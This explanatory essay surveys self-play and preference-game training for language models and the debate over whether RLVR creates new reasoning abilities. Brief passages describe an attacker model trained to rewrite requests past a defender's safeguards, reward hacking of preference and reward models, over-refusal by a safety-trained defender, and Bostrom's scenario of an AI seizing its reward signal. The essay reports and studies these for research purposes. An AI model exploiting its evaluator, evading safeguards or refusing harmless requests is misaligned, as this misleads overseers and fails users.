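Self-play with language models needs a game that they can play in text. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses Adversarial Taboo. An attacker knows a secret word and, without using it, tries to make a defender say it by accident. The defender tries to work out the word and announce it. If the word is "kettle", the attacker might ask what people boil water in for tea. The defender loses by answering "a kettle" but wins by announcing that the secret word is "kettle". A wrong guess also loses, and the game is a draw if the turns run out. A short program can decide the winner by looking for the word in the text.

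The method, called SPAG, started from LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B. These models did not follow the rules reliably, so they first imitated games that GPT-4 played against itself with 30,000 target words, much as AlphaGo first imitated human players. Each model then played both roles against a copy of itself, with target words from a list of 50,000. Cheng and colleagues trained on the recorded games with a policy gradient and a KL penalty, and repeated the process twice. They reinforced only the winner's moves, because training on losing moves made the models unstable. They also mixed in some ordinary SFT. The table gives the average over eight benchmarks, most of which test reasoning.

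| Stage | LLaMA-2-7B | Baichuan-2-13B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 49.17 | 54.21 |
| After imitating GPT-4's games | 50.22 | 55.45 |
| Imitation, then general SFT | 51.20 | 55.80 |
| One round of self-play | 51.69 | 56.09 |
| Two rounds | 52.19 | 56.52 |
| Three rounds | 52.58 | 56.75 |

The fairest baseline is the row with general SFT, since the self-play rounds also included SFT. Against that baseline, self-play added 1.4 points to LLaMA-2 and just under one point to Baichuan-2, less than half of each model's total improvement.

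Cheng and colleagues credit the adversarial design, partly because LLaMA-2 scored only 47.79 after self-play on Twenty Questions, a guessing game without an opponent. That score is weaker evidence than it seems, because imitating Twenty Questions games had already lowered the model's score to 46.43. Self-play then raised it by 1.4 points, about as much as the first round of Taboo self-play did after imitation. Self-play on another guessing game, about cities, did lower the score, but that game's topics were also much narrower.

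In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) made the training fully on-policy and needed no games from a stronger model. One model plays both sides of noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a three-card version of poker) and a simple negotiation game, with a prompt that specifies which player it is. It writes out its reasoning before each move. At the end of the game, the winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. REINFORCE then makes all the text the winner wrote more probable.

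The two roles need separate baselines. Suppose the player who starts at noughts and crosses wins 60% of games, draws 20% and loses 20%. That player's average reward is 0.4, and the other's is −0.4. Rewards in a zero-sum game always average zero across both roles, so a shared baseline corrects nothing, and a draw produces no update for either player. With a baseline for each role, a draw counts as −0.4 for the player who starts and +0.4 for the other. Without separate baselines, the models stopped reasoning, and their answers shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, often just the move.

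Liu and colleagues tested whether skill at these games carries over to eight unrelated benchmarks, mostly in mathematics. They compared self-play with SFT on 25,000 games played by a stronger model, Qwen3-32B.

| Model | Before training | SFT on expert games | Self-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
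| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play worked better than imitating expert games for every model, even though the expert was a larger model. But self-play added 8 to 10.5 points to the three base models and only 1 to 2 points to the two that had already been fine-tuned. For the two Qwen base models, imitation produced more than half the gain that self-play did. Much of the improvement may therefore come from practice at reasoning in a fixed format, which many kinds of fine-tuning would provide.

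The win rates are weaker evidence about the curriculum than Liu and colleagues suggest. A model trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, which they interpret as a sign that it was exploiting a static player. Throughout training, the self-play model won 51–52% of games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier, which they interpret as a sign of a constant challenge. But a model that had stopped learning would also win about half its games against its recent self. Results against an outside opponent are more informative. In six games against Gemini-2.0-Flash, three of them new to the model, the self-play model won 59.5% on average, compared with 18.7% for the untrained model. The instruction-tuned version of the same model won 57.6%, so self-play on three games did about as well as a general fine-tuning recipe.

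The reasoning scores are better evidence for the curriculum, since they levelled off in training against fixed models and collapsed in training against random players. Simple games such as noughts and crosses may be enough, because the game only has to stay challenging long enough for useful habits to form. In the model's transcripts from late in training, GPT-4.1 found case-by-case analysis in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. It found expected-value calculations in 78% of games but only 28% of the solutions.

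### When running code decides

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the board game with programming puzzles that the model sets for itself. As proposer, the model writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program and records the output. The model then acts as solver and sees the puzzle with one part missing.

A program that reverses a list and then drops the first item turns [1, 2, 3] into [2, 1]. The solver may have to predict this output from the program and the input. It may instead have to find an input that gives [2, 1]. [1, 2, 9] is also correct, because the checker runs the program and compares only outputs. Or the solver may have to write the program from a description and some examples. Python then tests it on unseen examples, which guards against shortcuts like those in the toy-train puzzles. Python also discards programs that crash, use risky packages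 or give different outputs when run twice.

The solver's basic reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The proposer's depends on how often the solver succeeds. If $\bar r$ is the share of correct attempts at a puzzle, the proposer gets

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1,\\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This reward is highest for puzzles that the solver usually fails but sometimes solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring puzzles of moderate difficulty. If the solver makes eight independent attempts and succeeds in each with probability $p$, the proposer's expected reward is $(1-p) - (1-p)^8$, which is highest at $p \approx 0.26$, or about one success in four attempts.

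When $\bar r = 0$, neither role earns anything. Without this exception, the two average rewards would always add up to 1, and the proposer could win by setting impossible puzzles. The full system's penalties for wrong and badly formatted answers also break the constant sum. The proposer therefore behaves more like a teacher than an opponent, and the minimax theorem gives no guarantee here.

The update is REINFORCE with a separate reward average and spread for each of the six combinations of role and puzzle type. The developers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. To avoid repetition, they prompt the proposer for puzzles unlike a few of its earlier ones.

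Training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average over programming and mathematics from 40.2 to 50.4. Zhao and colleagues compared it with earlier models of the same size, the best of which scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 collected problems. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though every training puzzle was about code. The gain increased with model size, from 5.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter version to 13.2 for the 14-billion one. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, less than with an existing method that uses collected problems. "Zero data" in the paper's title refers to fine-tuning data, since all these models had already learned from a great deal of human text and code.

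### When a reward model decides

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to score answers, because running Python code can't show whether an essay title is good or advice is helpful. One model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, acts as both a Challenger that writes instructions and a Solver that follows them. The Solver writes several answers to each instruction and trains on their scores relative to the group's average, as in GRPO. The Challenger's reward is the negative of that average, so it is rewarded for writing instructions that the Solver handles badly.

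This makes the game zero-sum, and training went wrong in two ways. With one reward model, the Solver learned to answer most instructions in Python, whether or not that helped. The Challenger drifted towards impossible demands. After 500 rounds it produced a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from ordinary ones, but after 1,500 it produced a request for a new programming language, combining Python and Haskell, in under 1,000 characters. A KL penalty kept the Challenger from producing meaningless text, but the game lacked Absolute Zero's rule that an unanswerable instruction earns no reward.

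To address this problem, Kuba and colleagues gave both players a second score, with a frozen copy of the starting model rating how clear the instruction is and how useful the answer is. If the Solver's average reward from the reward model is $V$ and the average quality score is $Q$, the Challenger gets $-V + Q$ and the Solver gets $V + Q$. The total is $2Q$, so the game is no longer zero-sum, and both are rewarded for sensible conversations. Kuba and colleagues report that training could then run "effectively, indefinitely".

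| Training | Win rate against the base model |
| --- | --- |
| GRPO on collected instructions | 40.9% |
| Zero-sum self-play | 40.1% |
| Self-play with the quality score | 40.6% |
| GRPO, then zero-sum self-play | 40.0% |
| GRPO, then self-play with the quality score | 43.1% |

These win rates leave out ties, and the base model would score about 33% against itself. Self-play without any collected instructions did almost as well as GRPO with them. Adding self-play after GRPO improved only the quality score. Performance rose sharply on open-ended conversation but fell on some typical chatbot requests. Both self-play versions used a reward model that other developers had trained on preferences, so they still depended on human judgment.

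Self-RedTeam, also from 2025, applies the idea to safety. One model alternates between an attacker, which rewrites a given request to get past the defender's safeguards, and a defender, which answers. A separate 7-billion-parameter classifier judges whether the request and the answer are harmful and whether the defender refused. The model is trained with a form of REINFORCE that normalises rewards separately for each role. In theory, a defender at the equilibrium of the zero-sum game gives a safe answer to any attack. However, this guarantee assumes that training reaches the equilibrium, and "safe" means only that the classifier would judge the answer safe.

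The main Self-RedTeam experiment started from a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its safety training removed. Self-play with some SFT reduced the success rate of one set of adversarial requests from 47.8% to 13.8%. Training only the defender, on a fixed collection of attacks and the same SFT data, reduced it to 25.1%. The co-trained attacker also produced more varied attacks, while an attacker trained against a fixed defender settled on a few patterns.

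Self-play made the model less helpful, though. It complied with 80.6% of harmless requests that resemble attacks, compared with 99.2% before training and 89.4% for the defender trained on fixed attacks. A version that answered without reasoning first let through only 0.6% of the adversarial requests but complied with just 47.0% of the harmless ones. The developers had made half of the initial requests harmless to discourage such refusals. A defender that refuses everything cannot lose a contest over harmful answers, but it is useless to most users. A purely zero-sum game leaves out the benefit both sides get when a harmless question is answered, so developers of safety games have to add it through the choice of requests, an extra reward or SFT.

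### The same updates as RLHF

Apart from AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, all of these systems use some form of the policy gradient.

| System | Other player | What decides the reward | Update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo, self-play stage | An earlier version | Rules of Go | REINFORCE |
| AlphaZero | Itself | Rules of the game | Imitation of its own search |
| SPAG | A copy | Search for the secret word | Policy gradient on recorded wins |
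| SPIRAL | Itself | Rules of three games | REINFORCE |
| Absolute Zero | Itself, setting puzzles | Python | REINFORCE with six baselines |
| Language Self-Play | Itself, writing instructions | Reward model | GRPO-style policy gradient |
| Self-RedTeam | Itself, attacking | Safety classifier | REINFORCE variant |

In the table, standard RLHF would have no other player, and it would use a reward model and PPO. Language Self-Play differs from it only in who writes the prompts. It is both adversarial and reinforcement learning, but its reward has the weakness Karpathy criticised in RLHF. Absolute Zero has no real adversary, but its reward comes from running code.

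### Preference games

RLHF can itself become a game. A reward model gives each answer a single number. This scoring works only if preferences are transitive, meaning that if people prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the assumption of transitivity a decisive disadvantage, because real preferences can be cyclic.

People can collectively prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60% of the time, even if no individual's preferences are circular. Suppose 20% of people rank the answers A, B, C, 20% rank them B, C, A, 20% rank them C, A, B, and the remaining 40% choose at random. The first and third groups, 40% of people, prefer A to B, and half of the random choosers add another 20%. The same count gives 60% for B over C and for C over A.

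No set of scores fits these results. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% preference means a score gap of $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. A would have to score 0.41 above B, B 0.41 above C, and C 0.41 above A, which would put A 1.22 above itself. If the data contain each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every comparison. A slight imbalance in the data makes one answer's score the highest. Without a KL penalty, the policy that maximises the reward always gives that answer, although people prefer one of the others to it 60% of the time.

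Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a model that looks at two answers together and predicts which one people prefer. The goal is a policy that no other policy beats:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that people prefer an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. The two players' payoffs always add up to 1, so the minimax theorem applies.

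To find the equilibrium in the example, let the opponent give the three answers with probabilities $q_A$, $q_B$ and $q_C$. Each answer's chance of winning is then

$$\begin{aligned}
A:&\quad 0.5 + 0.1\,(q_B - q_C),\\
B:&\quad 0.5 + 0.1\,(q_C - q_A),\\
C:&\quad 0.5 + 0.1\,(q_A - q_B).
\end{aligned}$$

If the opponent cannot be beaten, none of these exceeds 0.5. That requires $q_B \le q_C$, $q_C \le q_A$ and $q_A \le q_B$, so all three must be equal, and the only equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time. Munos and colleagues work through a similar case with three types of people and argue that the mixture reflects their differences better than the single answer a reward model would score highest. The mixture also shifts smoothly when the proportions of the groups change, while the reward-maximising policy can jump from one answer to another.

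The training step is almost the same as in RLHF. The current model and an opponent each answer a prompt, and the predicted probability that people prefer the model's answer is the reward in a regularised policy gradient. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), by Swamy and colleagues, uses the model as its own opponent. It samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each answer by the share of the others it beats.

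Simple self-play can cycle here, as in rock-paper-scissors. If the model gives A half the time and B and C a quarter each, A wins 50% of comparisons, B 47.5% and C 52.5%. The update makes C more likely and B less likely. Once C is common, B starts to win and replaces it, and so on. In many older algorithms, only the average over all past policies approaches the equilibrium, and storing every past version of a large model is impractical.

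Munos and colleagues instead use an opponent that mixes the current model with the initial one, by multiplying powers of their probabilities and rescaling. If the current model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the initial model gives each 0.5, an equal mixture gives 0.75 and 0.25. They prove that with this opponent the latest policy itself converges to the equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty, if the algorithm can set each answer's probability separately. A language model can't do that, because the probabilities of its answers depend on the same parameters. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses a more realistic case and proves that a simple self-play policy gradient converges. It also finds a possible source of instability, and stabilises the method by keeping each stage of training close to a reference point.

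In a preference game, as in Go self-play, the model plays an equally strong copy of itself, and there is a theorem about the equilibrium. But a network trained on human judgments still determines the winner. An answer that exploits errors in this preference model wins, and the copy's best response is to exploit them more effectively. The game solves the problem of circular preferences but does not reduce over-optimisation.

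### Where self-play stops improving

The essayist Gwern Branwen contrasts language models with AlphaZero in *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* (2025). Training a language model on its own selected outputs can help because the model doesn't have to repeat the computation used to find them. But language models lack a general way to improve without limit, whereas a program that can consult the game tree (all possible lines of play and their results) can correct even its systematic errors.

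In the discussion of *Planning in LLMs*, one commenter went further and argued that the methods of the time could not produce a "ChatGPT-Zero". The commenter questioned where the improvement would come from, since a student model that learns from a teacher model's verdicts gains no new facts about the world and would probably find nonsense that the teacher rates highly. The commenter also said that language models trained on their own outputs stop improving after two or three rounds. Another participant replied that progress should continue as long as recognising a good answer is easier than writing one, and that the resulting limit need not be low.

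The claim that gains run out after two or three rounds fits some of the evidence but does not hold in general. After imitation training, SPAG's three rounds added 1.5, 0.5 and 0.4 points to LLaMA-2's score, and SPIN's gains shrank in a similar way. But R1-Zero, trained with a checker, kept improving over thousands of steps. In Absolute Zero, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models were still getting better at their puzzles after 200 steps, by which point the 3-billion-parameter model had levelled off.

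The need for an outside check has held up better, including in work from 2026. RLAC failed when its validator's verdicts were random, and SPIN, which has no such check, showed no consistent advantage over SFT in Li and colleagues' tests. Python gives Absolute Zero something like a game tree because it can check the answer to any puzzle the system accepts, but running the code doesn't show whether a puzzle is worth solving. The proposer gets the same reward for a pointless puzzle as for an instructive one of the same difficulty.

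Loss of variety is harder to fix, because a reward for winning does not directly reward variety. AlphaGo's reinforcement-learning network suggested a narrower range of moves than the network that imitated people. The Challenger in Language Self-Play favoured structured instructions, which may explain the poorer results on ordinary chatbot requests. Self-RedTeam's more varied attacks suggest that a changing opponent helps, and asking for puzzles unlike the earlier ones also helps.

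None of these systems starts from random parameters and learns without any human text, as a literal "ChatGPT-Zero" would. AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves because a random game of Go still ends with a winner. Two untrained language models playing Adversarial Taboo would exchange random tokens, and almost every game would end in a draw.

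## Whether training produces behaviour the model did not already have

Many people who deny that RLHF is real reinforcement learning mean that it only selects among behaviours the model picked up in pretraining, whereas AlphaGo discovered moves nobody had taught it. Taken literally, the claim about selection is true of any training, because a language model gives every token some probability and so gives some probability to every possible text, including a correct solution to any problem that has one.

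A testable version of the question needs a limit on the number of attempts. For example, a model could count as already having a solution if it produces one within 256 attempts. Training would then have added something if, within that limit, the trained model solves problems that the original model does not.

### Counting attempts with pass@k

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, then

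$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k,$$

and the score on a test is the average over its problems. Consider a test with two problems. The base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, solves each of them 10% of the time. After training, it solves the first 80% of the time and the second never.

| Attempts $k$ | Base model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 40% |
| 4 | 34% | 50% |
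| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 32 | 97% | 50% |

The curves cross, at seven attempts, only because training lowered the model's success rate on the second problem. If the rate had risen on both problems, the trained model would have stayed ahead at every $k$.

A model can still gain new abilities when its average pass@k falls. Out of a hundred problems, for example, it might lose the ability to solve three but learn to solve one that the original model could not.

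### Base models catch up

The best-known evidence for the selection view comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared RLVR-trained models with their base models, including Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models scored higher at small $k$, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

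In a controlled run, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 had hardly changed. Pass@256 fell mostly after that.

Yue and colleagues also found that, of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model did not. When they raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's, it still fell behind at large $k$, so lower sampling randomness explains only part of the gap.

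When $k$ is large, a model may succeed by guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes a probability task with only 30 possible answers, on which a base model scored perfectly when given 8,192 attempts. Random guessing would almost certainly find the correct answer within 256. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve a given problem within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time.

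To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. They found at least one valid solution from the base model on five of the six problems they could judge, and from the trained model on four of six. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Guessing probably inflates the base models' scores in mathematics, but it doesn't explain the whole result.

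### Problems the base model never solves

*ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, came to the opposite conclusion. The researchers took a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers and trained it for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. On some tasks the starting model never gave a correct answer, however many samples they drew, while the trained model reached a pass rate of 100%. They attribute this to the length of the training and the unfamiliar tasks.

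The ProRL model did much worse on a test built for this question, performing poorly even with 1,024 attempts per problem. To build the test, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, started with 53,682 candidate problems in school-level competition mathematics. They removed problems that a checker might grade incorrectly, and kept only those for which a much stronger model could reproduce the official answer. The final set has 181 problems that at least one of their smaller models failed to solve in 1,024 attempts, including 41 that none of the base models solved.

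Both results can be right, because the starting model was already well trained in mathematics and logic puzzles gave ProRL more room for improvement. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) provides another example from outside ordinary mathematics, using a model that reads images of mazes. The base model solved none of the mazes with at least five steps and two turns in up to 512 attempts. After RLVR, the model solved about 10% of the mazes with two turns.

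Training can produce results like these even if it only makes existing skills more reliable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that errors multiply over a long solution. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and the model gets each step right 70% of the time. It will get all 50 right with probability $0.7^{50}$, or about 1 in 55 million, so it would almost certainly fail in 256 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the probability rises to $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%, and 256 attempts are almost certain to include a success. I would count solving the problem as new behaviour even though none of the steps is new, since skilled human work is largely made of steps that a beginner can already do some of the time.

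### Gains from uninformative rewards

Several groups had reported that models improve at mathematics even when the rewards are random or wrong, or when training uses a single problem, which seems to favour the selection view. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested when this happens. They used pass@k to judge how well a model could already do a task, then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different rewards. The table shows accuracy on the mathematics problems of MATH500 and on two kinds of logic task. In "Operation" problems, the model must apply a newly defined arithmetic symbol, and SynLogic contains synthetic puzzles.

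| Model and task | Before | Correct reward | Random reward | Incorrect reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

By their pass@k measure, Qwen was already strong at mathematics and both models were strong at the Operation tasks. Random and incorrect rewards improved results in these three cases. In the other three, they mostly had no effect or made results worse, except that random rewards improved Qwen's results on SynLogic. Training on one selected problem followed the same pattern. It raised Qwen's MATH500 score to 65.2, close to the result for the full dataset, but did not improve results on SynLogic.

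A random reward cannot tell the model which answers are right. If the reward $R$ does not depend on the answer, the average policy-gradient update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}[R-b]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x)\big] = 0,$$

because the probabilities of all answers always add up to 1, which makes the last average zero. Any improvement must therefore come from chance or from details of the algorithm, such as its limit on step size, pushing the model towards habits it already had.

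Another explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems in pretraining. When Wu and colleagues gave it the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, it completed the rest word for word 21% of the time. But it never did so for the Operation tasks, where random rewards helped too, so memorisation can't be the whole explanation.

These gains are the clearest cases of training that only brings out what a model can already do. They also provide a baseline for measuring how much more an informative reward contributes. For Qwen, correct rewards beat random ones by 13.5 points on MATH500 and by 32.4 points on SynLogic. A researcher who tested only Qwen on mathematics could easily conclude that the reward hardly matters.

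### Stronger evidence from 2026

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that ordinary RLVR mainly makes reliable correct solutions more frequent, rather than preserving rare ones or discovering new ones. Much of the work in 2026 is about whether this limit comes from reinforcement learning itself or from the usual way of applying it.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, blame the recipe. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems, with eight attempts at each problem per pass. If one of the eight is correct, the model's success rate is probably around one in eight, and its chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts is already

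$$1 - \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{256} \approx 1.$$

Further training on this problem can't raise pass@256, but it can narrow the range of answers the model gives. On two harder tests, training passes 5 to 20 raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They also followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During ordinary training, the model began to solve some of these, mostly early on, but it stopped solving a larger number of problems it could solve before. Pass@256 therefore fell overall and did not show the gains. Some of the apparent gains are luck, since a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row 37% of the time. Chen and colleagues analysed this noise separately.

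In another experiment, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Standard GRPO learns nothing from such problems, but they gave every wrong answer a reward of −1, which makes it less probable and leaves more probability for answers the model has not yet tried. On the difficult tests, pass@256 rose above the base model's.

A full method based on this idea raised pass@1 on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 28.5% to 37.1% and left pass@256 unchanged at 78.5%. On the 2025 AIME, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of only three problems out of 30. These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning need not shrink the range of problems a model can solve, but weaker evidence that it greatly expands that range.

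Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got larger gains by adding solutions from a teacher model. They tested five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families on three mathematics tests. Ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. In each round of their own method, they selected 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, ran SFT on the teacher's solutions and then continued with GRPO. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points above the base models'. The new solutions may have come largely from the teacher, so the result is more useful for showing how to get reinforcement learning past a barrier than for showing what it discovers alone.

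The pattern seems to persist at larger scale. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied RLVR directly to a pretrained model with a trillion parameters. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. They interpret this as discovery followed by sharpening. They also call pretrained knowledge a "rigid upper bound", but their runs don't test that claim. The plateau shows that the model stopped finding new solutions in one training run, and they expect longer answers to produce more.

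The early rise may also be partly a matter of format. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, studied Countdown, the number game described earlier, because a program can list every solution. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, for example, both $4 \times 7 + 5 - 9$ and $4 \times 9 - 7 - 5$ work. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with PPO and sampled 320 answers to each problem:

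| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@256 | Share of all solutions found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| Step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

The final model scores higher than the base model at every $k$ shown, but its pass@256 is a third lower than at step 50. Fewer than 3% of the base model's answers were in a valid format, so much of the early improvement may come from learning how to present an answer. Whether a run appears to expand or shrink a model's abilities can therefore depend on which starting point is used for comparison.

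To find out what had happened to the lost solutions, Zhou and Li gave the final model the opening of a solution it rarely chose, such as "4 ×", and had it write the rest. For these openings, the share of attempts that ended in a valid solution of that kind rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. The model could still complete many of the solutions, but it rarely started them. An ability can therefore appear lost under pass@k even when a three-character hint is enough to bring it back, and a base model may also have abilities that pass@k misses.

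*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features whose scores for reasoning were near zero early in training and clearly positive by the end. The features may be new, or training may have put existing ones to a new use. Even if the features are new, that doesn't establish that the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before.

### Whether self-play goes further

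If new behaviour came from having an opponent, self-play should do better on this test than training on fixed problems. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tested Absolute Zero, in which one model both sets and solves programming puzzles. They compared the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions with the Qwen2.5-Coder models they were trained from, on programming tests and the AIME. As with RLVR, the self-play models scored higher than the base models at small $k$ but lower at large $k$, although the drop at large $k$ was not statistically significant.

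Chae and colleagues suggest that self-play preserves more of the base model's range than RLVR does, because the puzzles keep changing. That is plausible, but they did not measure pass@k for an RLVR model with the same starting point. Their only direct comparison of the two methods was of how many parameters each changed. A comparison at large $k$, with the same base model and the same amount of training, still seems to be missing. Even that comparison would provide little evidence about zero-sum games, because Absolute Zero has no real adversary.

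### Whether reinforcement learning has to produce something new

The premises of the argument from novelty are that RLHF and RLVR only select among behaviours the model already has, and that real reinforcement learning does more. The first premise, which is factual, is roughly right about the overall effect of ordinary RLVR in mathematics but does not hold in every case. It is mostly untested for RLHF, because pass@k requires a way to tell whether an answer is right, and most of the tasks that developers use RLHF for have none.

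The second premise fails even for the stones game. An untrained program that moves at random will beat a perfect opponent from a pile of five a quarter of the time, because it has to choose correctly twice. Its chance of winning at least once in 16 games, its pass@16, is 99%. After training, it wins every game. This is ordinary reinforcement learning, yet pass@16 has barely changed and the program makes no move that it didn't sometimes make before.

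Before training, good play is far less likely in Go than in the stones game. AlphaGo Zero's untrained network also gave every legal move some probability, so literally, it too only selected among games it could already have played. But nobody could have found a champion's game by sampling from it. Yue and colleagues suggest that language models differ because pretraining both enables and confines exploration. Answers far from what the model already writes are mostly nonsense and earn no reward, so training rarely reinforces them. That is a reason to expect less novelty from RLVR than from AlphaGo Zero, but both systems learn from the results of their own attempts, and the difference here is in the starting point and the size of the search.

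Novelty is also a poor sign of reinforcement learning because imitation can produce it. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed above its base model at every $k$. A test based on novelty would therefore classify this SFT as reinforcement learning while excluding RLVR.

Making a rare answer common can also be very useful. If a model finds a correct proof once in a thousand attempts, someone without a checker has to find it among 999 wrong ones. If training raises the success rate to 90%, the same person can mostly rely on the first answer. The base model already had a high pass@1000, but only people who could reliably identify the right answer could benefit from it.

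By late 2026, AI systems had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, which shows that they can produce mathematics nobody had written down. The results don't show which stage of training was responsible, because the systems combine pretraining, several kinds of fine-tuning and a lot of computation when answering. Crediting reinforcement learning would require showing that the pretrained model fails when given the same problems, tools and number of attempts.

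## What the distinction means for safety

Warnings about reinforcement learning are older than RLHF. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that reinforcement learning typically creates a system that seeks to maximise a reward signal. He considered the approach unpromising because he expected a sufficiently intelligent system to take control of the signal, a failure called wireheading. Alex Turner, in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), called this "nonsense" and said that reinforcement learning methods such as RLHF had become the best tools for aligning AI systems.

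A commenter on Turner's post objects that Bostrom used "reinforcement learning" to mean training a network that acts on its own in the world and receives rewards for what happens there, whereas in RLHF people rate the network's outputs. An argument about the dangers of reinforcement learning applies to RLHF only if RLHF has the features the argument depends on.

### People as opponents or as judges

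Byrnes has a thought experiment about one such feature. Suppose developers hire Go players online, from beginners to experts, and train AlphaZero only on games against them, with no self-play. The players affect what the program learns, but it doesn't imitate them, take their advice or do what they want. It learns to exploit weaknesses in their play, perhaps with strange strategies that none of them would have thought of.

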